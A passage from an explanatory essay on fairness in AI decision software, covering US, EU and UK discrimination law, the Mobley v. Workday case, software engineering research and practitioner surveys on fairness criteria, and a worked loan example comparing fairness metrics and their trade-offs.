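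State laws differ on whether discrimination by AI must be intentional to be unlawful. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. A Texas law that took effect the same month requires intent to discriminate, which a disparate impact alone does not prove. Colorado's 2024 act went furthest, requiring developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against both unlawful treatment and unlawful impact. In 2025 the legislature postponed its start to June 2026, and a presidential order that December specifically criticized it. Because the act is so contested, its text may have changed since.

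The main US test case for hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Workday sells software that employers use to screen applicants. The plaintiff alleges that Workday blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). In 2024 the judge dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 she allowed older applicants across the country to join the age claim. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age out of its opinion, so its constitutional argument does not apply to that claim.

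The EU has no general fairness requirement for AI that could be compared with the criteria. Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026) carries the abstract of a study of four EU laws. The study found that the AI Act mentions fairness in its introductory recitals but imposes no fairness duty on anyone, and that legislators dropped a fairness principle the European Parliament had proposed. The Act does require providers of high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, to examine their data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination. This duty was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as December 2027. Davis and Schwemer expect any working definition of fairness to come from technical standards or from duties with other names, such as non-discrimination. In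 the meantime, the EU directives on direct and indirect discrimination apply whatever the technology.

The UK relies on the Equality Act and has no dedicated AI statute. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and asked for an AI bill and a new regulator. It also objected that technology companies can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to find bias. In the loan example, the lender would then be liable for a gap that only its supplier could trace.

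## Which definitions software engineers use, and how they choose

Courts usually judge a program only after it has affected people, so its developers have to choose a fairness criterion long before any ruling. To see which criteria researchers study most, Soremekun and colleagues collected 420 papers from software engineering, machine learning and related fields up to early 2022 and kept the 164 that treated fairness as a property of software. In software engineering venues, they report that 42.5% of the papers studied individual fairness and 35% group fairness. However, their breakdown lists 27% of papers as studying only individual fairness, 17% only group fairness and 23% both, which gives totals of 50% for individual fairness and 40% for group fairness. The exact shares are therefore doubtful, but individual fairness is the more studied of the two in both sets of figures.

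Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) found the opposite order in a later review, *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*. They searched the Scopus database for computer science papers that mention software and fairness, and narrowed 1,722 results to 95 studies. Of these, 56 dealt with group fairness, 36 with individual fairness and two with causal fairness.

The kind of work each review picked up probably explains part of the difference. In Nepomuceno and Petrillo's lists, group fairness appears in 34 of the 46 studies on implementation but only 18 of the 38 on testing. Test generators mostly look for pairs of people who differ only in a protected attribute, while methods for repairing a model usually aim at group statistics. Software engineering venues publish a lot of testing research. When de Souza Santos, Freire and colleagues (2024) searched ten years of leading software engineering conferences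 and journals by hand for *Software Fairness Debt*, 22 of the 39 papers they selected were about testing. Of the 39, 29 based their definition of fairness on the distinction between individuals and groups, eight defined it through features of the model or its metrics, and two gave no structured definition.

Nepomuceno and Petrillo also conclude that the field concentrates on "post-processing", the stage after training, with 45 studies against 33 on preparing data and 30 on training. But they count any work on a finished model as post-processing, and 33 of the 45 studies also appear in their list of testing studies. The count is therefore weak evidence about whether engineers prefer to repair a model's outputs. Reweighing, the repair method that the studies mention most often, changes the training data.

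Procedural fairness appears in definitions much more than in measurements. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) covers 45 reviews of fairness research in software engineering. All 45 define fairness by the distribution of results, and 19 also define it by how decisions are made. The most common metrics in these reviews, such as equalized odds and predictive parity, measure only the results. Nepomuceno and Petrillo's classification has no category for procedural fairness.

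Convenience explains some of these preferences. About 80% of the studies that Soremekun and colleagues reviewed dealt with age, race, gender or country, which are columns in public datasets and easy to alter. Of Nepomuceno and Petrillo's 95 studies, 48 use the Adult census data, 37 the German credit data and 30 COMPAS. An engineer can calculate a group metric from such a table in a few lines of code. Individual fairness requires a measure of how similar two people are, and Nepomuceno and Petrillo found no individual metric that researchers use consistently. They also suggest that group fairness attracts attention because people associate unfairness with large social disparities.

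### What practitioners use and what stops them

Ferrara, Sellitto and colleagues surveyed software engineers, data scientists and managers through a paid online panel in mid-2023 (*Fairness-aware machine learning engineering*, 2023). They kept 117 of 197 responses, discarding those that were unreliable or came from people without relevant experience. At least 65 of the 117 gave group criteria high marks for both clarity and usefulness, and 64 found individual criteria highly useful. Respondents found causal criteria harder to apply because someone has to work out the causal graph.

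The scores for individual criteria may be too high. The survey's example of such a criterion was fairness through unawareness, which requires developers only to leave a column out of the data, not to construct a measure of similarity. One respondent's example of an individual criterion was a college that admits the same distribution of students from every race, which is closer to statistical parity.

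In most fields, respondents ranked fairness below accuracy, security and other qualities. In law, they ranked fairness above accuracy, but only 17 people answered for the cluster of economic, legal and political software.

Interviews from 2024 suggest that less formal methods are common. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* draws on interviews with 22 people on four AI projects at one South American company. Data scientists and programmers did most of the fairness testing, without formal guidelines. They changed people's clothes and positions in images, generated artificial examples of missing groups, and checked accuracy, precision and recall (the true positive rate). They reported five obstacles: poor or unrepresentative data, too little time, a lack of suitable tools and metrics, gaps in the team's knowledge, and models whose workings they could not see.

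Accuracy is a poor check on fairness. The loan program is correct for 80 of 100 applicants in each group, and its precision is 80% in both. Only recall differs, at 86% in group A and 63% in group B, and the team will see this only if it calculates recall separately for each group.

In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) found the same confusion among 26 practitioners whose projects spanned 23 countries. Participants at first tended to confuse fairness with accuracy, and they described unclear definitions and little support for choosing metrics. Their teams often prioritized model performance, deadlines and missing features. The researchers also confused terms, describing demographic parity and statistical parity as two criteria that a system is unlikely to meet together, although both names refer to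 the same criterion.

Some developers think of fairness mainly as a matter of process. In *Assessing Perceived Fairness from Machine Learning Developer's Perspective*, Mishra and Khazanchi (2023) held online focus groups with nine data scientists and developers from three large US companies. The participants talked about business requirements, data collection and the steps before, during and after training, and Mishra and Khazanchi concluded that theories of procedural justice explain developers' views. The questions asked participants to think about "individual behaviors and processes", which may have steered the answers. The participants were also describing how a team builds an application rather than how the application decides about a person. A team could follow every step carefully and still release a lending program that gives applicants no reasons and no appeal.

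### How well the tools fit

Nguyen, de Lima and colleagues (2024), in *From Literature to Practice*, tried to install and use each of 41 published fairness testing tools within two hours, as a busy tester might. Only five passed. The other 36, including Themis and Aequitas, failed for reasons such as outdated languages, conflicting dependencies, broken links or inadequate instructions.

Only one of the five tools, Scikit-fairness, still received regular updates, and the others mostly worked with particular datasets. LTDD, which finds and removes unfair features, can check only one protected attribute at a time. All five require some knowledge of programming and machine learning. Nguyen and colleagues found that none was made to help professionals design and run fairness tests.

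Two hours may be too strict a limit. IBM's AI Fairness 360 also failed the test, yet 70 of the 117 people in Ferrara and colleagues' survey reported some experience with it. A team with a few days to spare has more than five options, but the interviewees in South America lacked time, among other things.

### Turning a definition into a requirement for the loan program

Boufaied and colleagues quote, as a bad example, the requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly regardless of their financial background. They object that developers cannot tell how to measure this. Taken literally, the requirement would also forbid the lender to consider income. To write a better one, the lender has to settle who is affected, which errors matter most, what data it can trust and hold, and how large a gap counts as a failure.

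The people affected include all 200 applicants, not only the 90 who get loans, and perhaps others who never applied because they expected a refusal. Boufaied and colleagues recommend that developers, policymakers, AI experts and lawyers agree on a definition early in the project. Their examples of who should take part don't include applicants, who know best how a refusal affects them.

The costs of errors can decide which group is worse off. The program wrongly refuses 8 people in A and 14 in B, and it lends to 12 people in A and 6 in B who default. Count a wrongful refusal as a harm of 1 and a default as a harm of c to the borrower:

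- Harm in A = 8 + 12c
- Harm in B = 14 + 6c

If a default does as much harm as a refusal (c = 1), the total harm is 20 in each group. If a default does half as much harm, the totals are 14 in A and 17 in B, which is a reason to compare true positive rates. If a default does twice as much harm, because it ruins the borrower's credit record, the totals are 32 in A and 26 in B, and false positive rates become more important.

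The data also limit the choice, because the criteria need different information.

| Criterion | Applicants' group | True labels | Other needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping test | Not needed | Not needed | A program that receives the group |
| Statistical parity | Needed | Not needed | None |
| Predictive parity | Needed | Only for borrowers | None |
| Equal opportunity | Needed | For everyone, including those refused | None |
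| Lipschitz condition | Not needed | Not needed | A measure of similarity |
| Counterfactual fairness | Needed | Not needed | A causal model |

A real lender never learns whether the 110 people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot check equal opportunity directly. It could lend to 20 randomly chosen low-income applicants in each group, but about 16 of each 20 would default, and each group's estimated repayment rate would still have a standard error of about nine percentage points. Predictive parity is much cheaper to check, and a lender may be tempted to choose it for that reason alone.

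If the lender isn't allowed to record group membership, it might guess the group from names or addresses. Random mistakes in these guesses make the gap in selection rates look smaller. If the lender misclassifies 20% of each group, it will measure selection rates of 54% and 36%, a gap of 18 points, when the real gap is 30.

A threshold needs a sample size as well as a maximum gap. Suppose the lender treats a gap of more than ten points as a failure. With 100 applicants in each group, a program with the same underlying approval rate of 45% for both groups would fail about one time in six by chance. With 1,000 in each group, it would almost never fail by chance.

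### Where guidance on the choice disagrees

Boufaied and colleagues say that practitioners get little guidance on which definition to adopt. Some of the theories described earlier do match criteria to circumstances, but they can lead to different rules for the same lender. Suppose employers have unjustly underpaid group B, the recorded incomes are nevertheless correct, and the lender has money for 90 loans.

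| Account | Question it starts from | Likely recommendation | Loans (A, B) | Loans repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedler and colleagues | Do the data measure the quality the lender wants to judge? | Treat people with similar data alike | 60, 30 | 72 |
| Heidari and colleagues | What are applicants morally accountable for? | Equalized odds, if the answer is whether they would repay | 49, 41 | 65 |
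| Binns | Why do the groups differ? | Statistical parity, because the cause is unjust | 45, 45 | 63 |

Friedler and colleagues would agree with Binns if the lender also accepted the moral reading of "we're all equal". Measuring the applicants cannot answer that question, so a team should write its assumption into the requirement, where others can challenge it.

A lender that accepts income as a legitimate reason could write: "In every batch of at least 1,000 applicants from each group, selection rates for applicants with the same income must differ between groups by no more than ten points, and so must the shares of borrowers who repay. If overall selection rates differ by more than ten points, the credit manager must review the use of income and publish the reasons for keeping it." The loan program would meet the numerical conditions but trigger the review.

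The phrase "every batch" matters because applicants change and lenders retrain their models. Soremekun and colleagues found no work in software engineering venues on fairness over time. Of the 95 studies Nepomuceno and Petrillo reviewed, only seven covered planning and nine covered maintenance.

### What happens to the other metrics

A team that improves one metric can make others better or worse. With 90 loans, the gaps between the groups are as follows, in percentage points.

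| Rule | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present program | 30 | 23 | 18 | 0 |
| Equal true positive rates | 7 | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| Equal selection rates | 0 | 7 | 9 | 20 |

Equalizing either selection rates or true positive rates also shrinks the other gap and the gap in false positive rates, but precision in group B falls from 80% to about 60%. The three metrics that Nepomuceno and Petrillo found to be most common measure gaps in selection rates, in true positive rates, or in both kinds of error rate. Published results can therefore show a method improving on all three without reporting that precision got worse.

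Experiments on real data show a similar pattern within each group. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) compares eight bias mitigation methods on tabular data. All eight tended to raise the disadvantaged group's selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate, and to lower all three for the advantaged group. The share of tasks with a large change varied by method, as the table shows.

| Change | Share of tasks |
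|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group's selection rate rises | 37.5% to 84.4% |
| Disadvantaged group's true positive rate rises | 21.9% to 87.5% |
| Advantaged group's selection rate falls | 31.3% to 62.5% |
| Advantaged group's true positive rate falls | 25.0% to 62.5% |

The study calls this a zero-sum trade-off and contrasts it with levelling down, which earlier work had found in software for images and language. The figures are counts of tasks, not people, so they do not show that one group's losses equal the other's gains. In many tasks the advantaged group had no large loss. The disadvantaged group's false positive rate also rose. In lending, this means more loans to people who will default, so narrowing the gap may leave some of the people it was meant to help in debt.

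Side effects can also reach protected attributes that the team did not consider. In tests by Galhotra and colleagues, a decision tree constrained to avoid gender discrimination discriminated by race. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* examines such effects for several mitigation methods and tests a method that adjusts correlations in the training data. The best version of that method reduced intersectional gaps in selection rates by 38.5%, in average odds (true and false positive rates together) by 42.2% and in true positive rates by 34.0%.
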